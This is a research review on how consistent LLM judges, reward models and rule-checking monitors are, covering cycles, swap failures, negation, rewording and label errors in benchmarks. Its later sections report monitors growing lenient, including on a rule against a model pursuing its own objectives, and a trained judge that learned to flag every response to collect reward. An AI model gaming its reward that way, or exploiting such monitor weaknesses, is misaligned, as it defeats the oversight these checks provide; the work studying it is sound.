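Taking the majority of an odd number of verdicts removes the noise from orderly preferences, but it doesn't help with true ties because it always produces a winner. Allowing ties solves this problem, and most of the real cycles remain.

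SAGE and *TrustJudge* both require that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. This is valid if a tie means that two answers are exactly equal, but not if it means that they are too close to tell apart. Suppose three answers have qualities of 1, 2 and 3, and a judge can only detect differences of 2 or more. It correctly ties the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but prefers the third to the first. To avoid counting this as an error, a tester can count only cycles in which every verdict is a clear win.

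The distinction affects *TrustJudge*'s results, because most of its transitivity violations involved ties. The standard method collects a verdict in each order and records a tie if the two differ, so many of the ties are really swap failures. Wang, Song and colleagues instead add up the judge's probabilities from the two orders and choose the outcome with the highest total. If a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better in one order and 45% in the other, the standard method records a tie, but A wins by 1.25 to 0.75 under theirs.

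This reduced the share of sets of five answers with a violation:

| Judge | Standard method | Combined probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The improvement helps anyone who needs a ranking, but it doesn't mean the judge has become more consistent, because the method averages out the position bias without removing it. Agreement with the reference preferences also rose, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. Some of that gain is automatic, because the measure counts every tie as wrong when the reference label is a winner rather than a tie.

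Liu and colleagues found that models with more cycles also tended to give less consistent answers when asked the same question ten times, which suggests that noise causes many cycles. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered transitivity on the SummEval summaries for all ten models; for Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 94.8% to 74.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning changes the standard from one comparison to the next. In SAGE, by contrast, most judges became less consistent on easy pairs when they had to answer without explaining, so the effect of reasoning seems to depend on the judge and the task.

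Noise is a much weaker explanation for swap failures. Feng and colleagues had a judge compare each of 800 pairs 20 times, and report that at least 97% of verdicts should match the most common one for that pair. At that rate, noise would affect at least one of the two verdicts in no more than about 6% of pairs. This is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's swap failure rate of 7.2% on the easy version, but far below the 13 judges' rates of 25% to 57% on the hard one. The hard pairs may be noisier than those 800. Near-ties don't justify the remaining failures, because a judge that finds two answers equal can declare a tie in both orders.

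Sampling a judge repeatedly can't remove an error that it makes every time. Yang and colleagues found that the errors in repeated samples from Qwen3 judges on LLMBar had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Taking the majority of five verdicts instead of using one raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. A cycle or swap failure that persists across many repetitions is therefore a stable feature of the judge.

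Even a stable cycle can have an innocent cause if the judge weighs several criteria. Suppose the three explanations of the blue sky rank like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A judge that prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria is following a clear rule, and it ranks the answers consistently on each criterion. But it will still produce the cycle from the start of this section, so its rule can't give an overall ranking of the three answers.

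A tester can check whether mixed criteria cause the cycles by asking about one criterion at a time. Gupta and Kumar still found cycles when they did this, so mixed criteria can't be the whole explanation, although a criterion such as fluency may itself have several parts. On the hard version of SAGE, Feng and colleagues tried a related remedy in which the judge wrote a set of criteria for each question and then used it for every pair of answers. IPI fell by 16% and TOV by 11%. They take this as proof that judges change their criteria from pair to pair, but most of the inconsistency remained even when the judge used the same criteria throughout.

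### Making judges more consistent

Liu and colleagues tried to improve consistency by repairing the preferences that judges learn from. They give each answer a win-loss rate:

win-loss rate = (wins − losses) / comparisons

Suppose annotators preferred A to B, B to C, C to A, A to D, and D to C. A has two wins and one loss, for a rate of 1/3. B and D each have one win and one loss, for a rate of 0, and C has one win and two losses, for a rate of −1/3. The method ranks A first, B and D tied in the middle, and C last. It then generates new comparisons from this ranking, which reverse the preference for C over A and include no comparison between B and D.

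To test the method, they took human comparisons of summaries, reversed 10% of the labels to simulate noise, and trained Llama 3 8B on different versions of the data:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Same preference after swap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
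| Repaired, with "which is worse?" questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on any comparisons, even noisy ones, produced most of the gain in transitivity and swap consistency. The repair added about three points to each, but it also doubled the number of comparisons, so the extra data may explain part of that increase. Only training directly on negated questions improved consistency on negation. None of the repairs improved agreement with people.

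Repairing the verdicts afterwards doesn't seem to improve accuracy either. A cycle doesn't show which of its verdicts is wrong, and when Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, the resulting rankings agreed with human ratings no better overall than rankings based on counting wins.

Another approach is to combine several judges. In SAGE, a panel of three strong models had an IPI of 24.5% on the hard version, barely below its best member's 25.0%. Debate between copies of one model usually made judgments less consistent, and raised Qwen3 4B's IPI on the easy version from 13% to 33%.

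Qian and colleagues give more weight to judges whose preferences fit together. They add a number σ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model and divide the difference in strength by it:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((s_A − s_B) / σₖ))

A judge with a small σ separates good answers from bad ones sharply, so the method gives its verdicts more weight. The method estimates σ and the strengths together, without human labels. On SummEval, 1/σ had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from cycles and 0.72 with how well each judge's rankings matched human ratings. However, weighting the judges this way raised the final ranking's correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.494 when all eight judges had equal weight to 0.505.

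Qian and colleagues warn that the method can't correct a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers.

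## Which consistency checks can a reward model fail?

A reward model that gives each answer a single number can't fail the swap and cycle tests that other judges sometimes fail. Suppose it scores three answers to one question 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3. The first beats the second and the second beats the third, so the first must also beat the third. A cycle would require 0.3 to be greater than 2.1. Swapping the order of the answers can't change the result either, because the model reads each answer separately.

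Any three numbers pass in the same way, so a perfect result doesn't show that the scores are good. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in up to half of the pairs. Swapping half of them turns the labels into pure noise. The resulting scores correlated with answer length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. Such a model would still pass both tests every time.

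The guarantee depends on recording one score per answer. If a language model writes the scores and the tester samples a new score for each comparison, an answer may get 7 against one rival and 8 against another, and cycles can appear. Reward models that read two answers together and choose one have no such guarantee and can fail both tests, as other judges do. Any critiques they write can also conflict with their verdicts.

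### Why scores for different instructions may not be comparable

The checks that a single score can fail involve a change to the instruction or to the wording. Many of these models learn from pairs of answers to the same instruction, using the Bradley-Terry model. Training minimises this loss:

loss = −log P(y⁺ beats y⁻)

Here x is the instruction, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score for one instruction changes neither the loss nor the ranking of the answers. An answer that scores 5 on one instruction therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another.

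This matters when developers use the scores to pick training data from a pool that covers many instructions. For six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each answer's score the average score of some other answers to the same instruction. No ranking within an instruction changed, but the average helpfulness of the top-scoring 30% of the pool fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Two versions of a model can therefore get identical results on every check that compares answers to the same instruction, yet differ in how well they select training data.

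It also limits what a tester can conclude from contradictory answers. Some reward models estimate the probability that an answer is correct. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward for a mathematical solution this way. If two answers contradict each other, at most one is correct, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A model that gives 0.7 to "91 is prime" and 0.6 to "91 is composite" has overrated at least one of them. Bradley-Terry scores have no such limit, so both answers can score 8, or both −8, without being inconsistent.

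### Contrast Instructions

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of whether reward models match answers to instructions. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a chatbot with a reward model built from human preferences.) Its benchmark, Contrast Instructions, draws on four datasets covering question answering, translation, summaries and paraphrases. A program searched each dataset for pairs of instructions with similar but not equivalent wording, and kept the answer that people had preferred for each instruction. In one pair, one instruction asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

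Let A and B be the two instructions, and a and b their answers. The benchmark has two measures:

- **Response consistency** is the share of cases in which r(A, a) > r(A, b), so that the right answer beats the other one.
- **Instruction consistency** is the share in which r(A, a) > r(B, a), so that an answer scores higher under its own instruction.

Shen and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, and compared them with the majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 cases. The last column shows how often the models preferred the right answer on the datasets' ordinary tests.

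| Judge | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| With both repairs | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| Trained on similar contrasts | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | – |

A model that ignored the instruction would prefer the same answer under both instructions, so it would be right for one and wrong for the other, and score 50% for response consistency. The standard models did little better, although they were right about three-quarters of the time on the ordinary tests. Those tests evidently contained many pairs in which one answer was better regardless of the question.

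The low scores for instruction consistency are harder to interpret. This measure compares scores across instructions, which Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. If a model happened to add 10 to every score under B, it would fail even if it ranked the answers perfectly under both instructions. A fairer test is whether

r(A, a) + r(B, b) > r(A, b) + r(B, a)

Each instruction and each answer appears once on each side, so any amount that a model adds for one of them cancels out.

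Neither measure is a rule of logic, because the other answer may also be good. In one paraphrasing example, both tweets report that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback picked in the draft, and the preferred paraphrase of either tweet would also work for the other. This is probably part of why even people matched the expected verdict only about 82% of the time.

The first repair replaces words in the training answers with synonyms. It makes five versions of each example and trains on one that lies at the edge of the group, so the amount of training data stays the same. The second averages a new answer's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together they closed only about an eighth of the gap in response consistency between the reward model and people.

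Shen and colleagues tested whether a reward model's consistency affects the chatbot trained with it. They trained one chatbot with a standard reward model and another with a reward model that had also learned from contrasting instructions. GPT-4 rated the second chatbot higher on a scale from 1 to 10, both for single questions (3.89 against 3.44) and for longer conversations (3.18 against 2.39). Human raters found its answers more useful (57.8% against 50.9%) but hardly more factual (50.0% against 49.1%). This is modest evidence that a more consistent reward model produces a better chatbot. The experiment compared only two chatbots, and the contrasting instructions may have taught the reward model more than consistency.

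Newer reward models do far better on an easier version of the test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired each answer with its own instruction and four random ones. Their six models scored the right instruction highest for 88% to 99% of answers, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With three related instructions in place of the random ones, two of the models still scored the right instruction highest at least 94% of the time. But when the researchers replaced every answer with the same polite sentence, those two still scored the original instruction highest in 43% and 47% of cases, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Their scores therefore partly reflected the instruction itself rather than how well the answer fit it, which is the weakness of comparing scores across instructions.

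### Removing or changing the question

Xu and colleagues altered the questions given to reward models that grade mathematical solutions. They removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or changed its numbers. Removing the question changed the scores least, and changing its numbers generally changed them most.

They also measured how well the scores picked a good solution. A language model wrote 8 or 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one. These are the average shares of problems solved on four benchmarks:

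| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, choosing from 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on final results, choosing from 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on single steps, choosing from 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the reward models kept roughly 70% to 80% of the improvement from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem.

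The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second goes too far. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and aim, so a reader without the question could also spot many bad solutions. And the results for wrong questions are largely what a good reward model should produce. If the question belongs to another problem, nearly every solution is wrong and there is no reason to prefer one to another, so selection should be no better than random, as it was for both Llama models. Changing the numbers also usually makes the old solution wrong, so its score should fall. The Skywork model is more suspicious, because it kept about half of its small advantage with the wrong question.

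Omitting parts of the input helps show which ones a score depends on, but it isn't strictly a consistency check because no rule determines how the score should change when the question is removed.

### Rewording the instruction or the answer

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. For example, they paraphrased texts, added typos, put ten quotation marks around everything, and wrote "# bad" after each line of a correct program. They compared rankings rather than raw scores because stray quotation marks may justify a lower score but affect both answers equally.

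All ten reward models in the study lost accuracy when the test items were altered, sometimes falling below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the right solution always gives its result in a box and the wrong one under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had partly learned the format. Of the seven models that give a single score, the best one on the original items was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 alterations.

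They then trained a model to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. With s as the human rating, the loss is:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + 10 × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term keeps the scores close to the human ratings. The table shows accuracy before and after the alterations:

| Items | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Repaired, original | Repaired, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
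| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The repair roughly halved the loss of accuracy on altered chat items, partly because the repaired model started with lower accuracy. On safety items, the repaired model lost less only because it started lower, and it was less accurate than the standard model on both the original and altered items. Oddly, training on paraphrases hardly helped with paraphrases of hard chat and reasoning items, where most of the benefit was on other alterations. When each model chose the best of 64 answers, another language model judged the repaired model's choice better in up to 59% of comparisons.

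A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), tests whether a reward model's rankings change with what an instruction asks for but not with how it is worded. For each task, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then an instruction for each answer that makes it the best fit of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one instruction asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each instruction comes in three wordings. The benchmark measures how often a model ranks the intended answer first and how often all three wordings produce the same ranking of the four answers.

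| Model and method | Intended answer first | Same ranking for all wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, single score | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, ranks the whole list | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks the whole list | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 235B, writes a score for each answer | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, writes a score for each answer | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| A model that ignores the instruction | 25% | 100% |

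The last row is calculated for a model that ignores the instruction. Such a model would rank the answers the same way every time, and its top-ranked answer would be the intended one for one instruction in four. Stability under rewording therefore means little unless the ranking also changes when the instruction's meaning changes. Skywork and Qwen3 chose the intended answer equally often, but Skywork's rankings were far more stable. Random variation in Qwen3's written rankings probably explains part of the difference, since a single-score model like Skywork gives the same input practically the same score each time.

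The Skywork model looks much more stable in *Poolwise*, where rewording the instruction accounted for only about 3% of the variance in its scores. This implies that rewording typically moves a score by about 0.17 standard deviations (the square root of 0.03). A shift of that size is small compared with the gap between a good answer and a bad one, but it can easily reorder four competent answers that differ mainly in style, so the two results are compatible.

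*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar advantage for specialised models that score recordings of a task. Their verdicts changed less when the task was paraphrased than the verdicts of general-purpose models that read images and text. Some models that were accurate on average still changed their verdicts after a paraphrase, and some stable models were consistently wrong.

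### Negated instructions

A tester can ask a judge that compares answers which one is worse, but a single-score model takes only an instruction and an answer, so the tester has to negate the instruction. For example, "Paris" should score lower than "Madrid" when the instruction is to name the capital of Spain, and higher when the instruction is to name a city that isn't the capital of Spain.

Negating the instruction should reverse the preference only if one answer satisfies the original instruction, the other satisfies its negation, and the two don't otherwise differ. If the instruction changes from "write a poem that rhymes" to "write a poem that doesn't rhyme", a reader may reasonably prefer an excellent rhyming poem to a bad unrhymed one under both instructions. Short factual answers are therefore the safest to use for this check.

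Language models often fail to account for negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when the question was negated, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" They tested models that write answers, not reward models. But developers usually build reward models from language models, so reward models may well have the same weakness. Testing for it takes few resources.

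### How reliable are the preference labels?

Many of these tests report accuracy, which depends on reference labels, and preferences are harder to label than facts. For HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate a single rater's reliability at 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the method, where 1 means no random error. The dataset also records which of two answers people preferred. Of 6,667 pairs with a clear preference, the preferred answer had the same helpfulness rating as the other in 1,052 (16%) and a lower one in 121 (2%). These pairs are worth rechecking, though they aren't strict contradictions, since people may prefer an answer for reasons other than helpfulness.

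*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the HH-RLHF test set in which a statistical method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs as suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of those labels to be wrong. When two other models also examined the pairs, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The error count varies fivefold depending on how many models must agree, and all three models were themselves automated judges.

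The largest audit covers the benchmarks that rank reward models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. For each item they compared two explanations. In one, the chance of matching the label approaches 100% as models get better; in the other, it approaches zero. If the second fits the answers better, the label is suspect. The rates for some groups of items were:

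| Benchmark and items | Source of the label | Suspect labels |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | Errors planted in the worse answer | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | A program that checks one requirement | 21% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | Exam answer keys | 14% |
| RewardBench, chat | Human preferences | 13% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | Program tests and human checks of steps | Under 1% |

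The worst group of labels comes from pairs that match a very short correct answer with a detailed answer containing a planted error. A reader may reasonably prefer the detailed answer if the error is minor. Other labels favor an answer that meets a formal requirement but misses the point of the request, and some repeat mistakes from an older dataset.

A separate review by GPT-5.4 found that 81% of the suspect labels were wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. These rates imply that about 6.6% of all the labels have one of these problems, and that the method missed roughly four in ten of them. The method can also flag a correct label when strong models share a mistake, because their agreement looks the same as it would if the label were faulty.

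The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the suspect preference labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have included the benchmark items, or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Either would raise its score without making it a better judge.

If every suspect label in RM-Bench's hard chat items were wrong, a perfect reward model would score only 68% on those items. In a rewording test, a model that switches from the wrong answer to the right one on a mislabelled pair appears to get worse. Accuracy can also hide changes in opposite directions, so the share of preferences that changed is at least as large as the drop in accuracy that Wu and colleagues report. Counting the changed preferences directly avoids both problems.

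Such errors do much less harm in training than in testing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained with half of its labels replaced by random ones still scored 75.7% on RewardBench. High benchmark accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a reward model's preference data is clean.

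## Do verdicts from monitors and rule-based judges fit together?

A monitor often checks a response against a list of rules, such as a company's policy for its chatbot. A response complies with the list exactly when it breaks none of the rules. A tester can therefore ask a judge about the whole list, ask it about each rule separately, and see whether the verdicts match.

Liao and colleagues ran this check on 57 rules, a simplified version of the specification in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. The rules range from "Be warm" to "Do not encourage self-harm". They record a judge's verdict Y as 1 for "yes, this is a violation", ½ for "unsure" and 0 for "no". A judge is inconsistent on a scenario if:

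Y(ruleset) ≠ max(Y(rule 1), …, Y(rule 57))

If any rule gets a "yes", the maximum is 1, so the verdict on the ruleset must also be "yes". If no rule gets a "yes" but at least one gets an "unsure", the verdict on the ruleset should be "unsure".

The researchers used 500 scenarios, each with a user's prompt and a model's response, and asked every question five times. The six judges were Olmo 3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Muse Glimmer 30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, none of them among the strongest public models.

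### The same rules, judged together and separately

In one version of the test, the judge read all 57 rules and wrote a verdict on each before giving its verdict on the ruleset. These verdicts were almost perfectly consistent. In the other version, the judge assessed each rule in a separate call, and the results often conflicted with its verdict on the ruleset. The inconsistency rate was roughly 10% to 30% with two randomly chosen rules, depending on the judge, and 40% to 80% with all 57.

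The judges could evidently combine verdicts correctly, so the conflict must come from changes in their verdicts on individual rules. When the other rules were present, the violation rate changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and nearly all these changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were on style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational", but all six judges also became more lenient on the rule that a model must not pursue objectives of its own.

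In one scenario, a parent asked for a plain answer on whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old. The response called it generally safe for short-term use, gave a dose, and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 assessed only the rule against giving regulated advice, it found a violation, citing the dose and the personal recommendation. When it assessed the full list of rules, it considered the same point and noticed that the response didn't suggest asking a paediatrician, but concluded "I don't see major violations here". It had been asked whether the response broke any rule, but it seems to have looked only for serious violations.

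In another scenario, a passenger who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take the wheel from a husband who was more drunk, and the response said yes. When GPT-OSS 120B saw only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, it judged that the response broke that rule. Given the full list of rules, it judged instead that the response encouraged safe behaviour. The stricter verdict is easier to defend, because the response told somebody who had been drinking to drive.

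### False alarms in a long list

The inconsistency rate would grow with the length of the list even if the full-list verdicts were perfect, because each separate verdict is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, independently for each rule. It will then find at least one violation in 4% of flawless responses if there are two rules, and in 68% if there are 57:

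1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 68%

If the same judge read the full list and correctly found no violation, the test would record an inconsistency in all those cases. Some of the apparent leniency could therefore be the judge correcting false alarms.

Liao and colleagues tested whether random variation explains the growth. Let f be the probability that the full-list verdict takes a given value (yes, unsure or no), and m the probability that the combined separate verdicts take it. Then:

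expected inconsistency = average self-disagreement + ½ × the sum of (f − m)² over the three values

Self-disagreement is how often one method gives different results on two runs. For example, suppose the full-list method returns "yes" 20% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the separate method returns "yes" 90% of the time. Their self-disagreement rates are 32% and 18%, which average 25%. The second term adds 49 percentage points, for a total inconsistency of 74%.

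In the experiment, self-disagreement stayed low and roughly constant as the list grew, and replacing single verdicts with the median of five made little difference. Random variation is therefore not the main cause. But these results would not reveal false alarms that recur consistently, so they don't show how many of the separate verdicts are wrong.

### Can other rules properly change what a rule means?

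Lawyers could object to the whole test because a rule read alone can set a different standard from the same rule read with the others. The "whole-text canon", a principle for interpreting statutes, requires a reader to interpret a text as a whole. The "harmonious-reading canon" adds that provisions should be read as compatible where possible. OpenAI's list contains both "Be thorough but efficient" and "Be concise and conversational". A judge that sees only the second may reasonably fault a long answer, while a judge that sees both may reasonably accept it. Neither verdict has to be a mistake, because the judges are applying different standards.

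Liao and colleagues accept that context can matter, but argue that the law handles such interactions openly, in statutes or through settled hierarchies such as the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which puts federal law above conflicting state law. In a judge model the interaction is hidden, so the people who wrote the rules may not find out that the judge treats an absolute prohibition as one consideration among many.

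This is a good reason to measure the effect, but it doesn't show that the lenient verdicts are wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the specification has no recorded correct answers. Courts also apply these canons when the statute doesn't include an instruction to do so, although they publish their reasons.

Liao and colleagues addressed part of the objection in a further experiment. They gave the judges the hierarchy from OpenAI's original specification and explained how it worked. It has five levels of authority, and neither developers nor users can override the 20 rules at the top, or root, level. Inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and did not change significantly for Olmo. The researchers then stopped counting cases in which the full-list verdict missed only violations of lower-ranking rules. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of scenarios, and a lower-ranking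 rule can't justify overlooking a root-level violation.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found a similar effect with grading criteria, which are less likely than rules of conduct to compete. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria whether it judged them separately or together, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of responses. The second figure is low mainly because every verdict has to match, as with the set scores of other benchmarks. When the judges repeated an assessment under the same conditions, at least 98% of their verdicts stayed the same.

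Tests against reference labels could show which kind of verdict to trust. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges are more accurate when they assess one criterion at a time than when they assess a whole checklist. However, the way the researchers built the benchmark favours this result. Four models first assessed whole checklists, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed, so at least one model got each item wrong when using a checklist. The same models then reassessed these criteria one at a time, and their unanimous verdicts became the labels for the easier items. People who checked 160 of the benchmark's labels agreed with 85% of them.

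### Changing the prompt, the judge or the rules

Liao and colleagues compared three prompts. The first simply asked whether the response broke any rule. The second encouraged the judge to consider every rule before answering, and the third required a written verdict on each one. These were the inconsistency rates with all 57 rules:

| Judge | Simple question | Encouraged to consider each rule | Required to write each verdict |
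|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Encouragement made three judges significantly more consistent and none less consistent. Requiring written verdicts helped Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna but made Muse Glimmer and Claude less consistent. Even with the best prompt for each judge, the rates ranged from 38% to 66%.

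Training had a larger effect. The researchers rewarded Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on the ruleset matched the one implied by the original model's verdicts on single rules. On held-out scenarios, the inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the ruleset but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so it had mostly learned to make its ruleset verdicts agree with its single-rule verdicts. This training uses the single-rule verdicts as the standard without showing that they are correct. Liao and colleagues say that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid.

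The same method made Qwen3 8B much more consistent, but afterwards it almost always answered that the response broke the ruleset. The reward for "yes" helps to explain this. If pᵢ is the probability that the original model does not find rule i broken, then:

reward for "yes" = 1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₇

If every pᵢ is 0.98, a "yes" scores 0.68 on average, whatever the response contains. A judge can therefore score well by flagging every response, which would make it useless as a monitor.

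The last method, RuleForge, rewrites the rules and leaves the judge unchanged. One agent looks for scenarios in which the rules are ambiguous, and another revises the rules to remove the ambiguity. The researchers ran RuleForge ten times and kept the two rulesets with the highest training rewards. With these rulesets, 17.8% and 21.4% of held-out scenarios went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4.0% became inconsistent.

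Both revised rulesets state which rules take priority. One puts the user's explicit instructions ahead of the safety and legal rules, whereas in OpenAI's original hierarchy a user can't override a root-level rule such as the one against encouraging self-harm. Liao and colleagues consider the revision a valid reading of their simplified list, which has no hierarchy, but they warn that people should check RuleForge's output. This check is needed because a ruleset can become easier to apply consistently while protecting people less.

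### "And", "or" and "not" in fact-checking

A verdict on a ruleset is a long "or": the response breaks rule 1, or rule 2, and so on. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, tested "or" together with "and" and "not". Let V be 1 if the judge accepts a claim and 0 if it rejects it. For any claims p and q, the rules are:

- V(not p) = 1 − V(p)
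- V(p and q) = min(V(p), V(q))
- V(p or q) = max(V(p), V(q))

The researchers took claims from large databases of facts and gave each judge some relevant entries as context. In one case, Llama 2 7B rejected the claim that artistic gymnastics is played in Brazil and accepted that it was a sport at the 2012 Olympics. It then accepted the two claims joined by "and", although the combined claim is true only if both parts are.

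They also trained three small models on labelled claims from Freebase, one of the databases. Averaged over all the tests, accuracy rose from 69% to 88% and consistency from 74% to 88%. The averages hide an odd pattern, which is clearest for Gemma 2B on claims from NELL, a database that the researchers left out of the training:

| Claims tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
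|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | 81% | 94% | 62% | 89% |
| "And" | 33% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| "Or" | 75% | 88% | 98% | 87% |

Before training, the model misjudged two-thirds of the "and" claims, but its verdicts on them were usually consistent with its verdicts on their parts. On "or" claims, it became less consistent as it became more accurate.

A tendency to accept everything would explain both results. A judge that accepts every claim obeys the rules for "and" and "or". If true and false parts are equally common and independent, this judge is right about 25% of "and" claims and 75% of "or" claims, close to Gemma's 33% and 75%. It breaks only the rule for "not", because it accepts both a claim and its negation. A tester who checks "and" or "or" should therefore also check "not".

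To negate the claim that Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam, the researchers replaced Hanoi with another place, which is not strict negation. Two claims that differ in this way could both be false, and for some relations, such as winning an award, both could be true. The check works only because one claim is labeled true in the database and the other false, so it depends on reference labels. A strict negation, such as "Hanoi is not the capital of Vietnam", would avoid that dependence.

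Adding clearer instructions alone did not help the three small models. Ghosh and colleagues report that it was usually enough for Llama 2 70B and GPT-4o, which are larger but now old.

### Asking a judge to verify and to refute

A tester can also leave the claim unchanged and reverse the question. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, ask a judge in one prompt whether it can verify an answer and in another whether it can refute it. The two replies have four possible combinations. The last column gives their shares for the three larger models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

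| Can verify | Can refute | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 23% |
| No | Yes | False | 36% |
| Yes | Yes | Both | 31% |
| No | No | Neither | 11% |

A judge contradicts itself if it both verifies and refutes a claim, since nobody can correctly prove a claim and also disprove it. Doing neither is consistent, and may be the most sensible response. For example, one judge would not verify the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because indigenous people and Norse explorers had arrived earlier. It would not refute the claim either, because the date is right from a European point of view.

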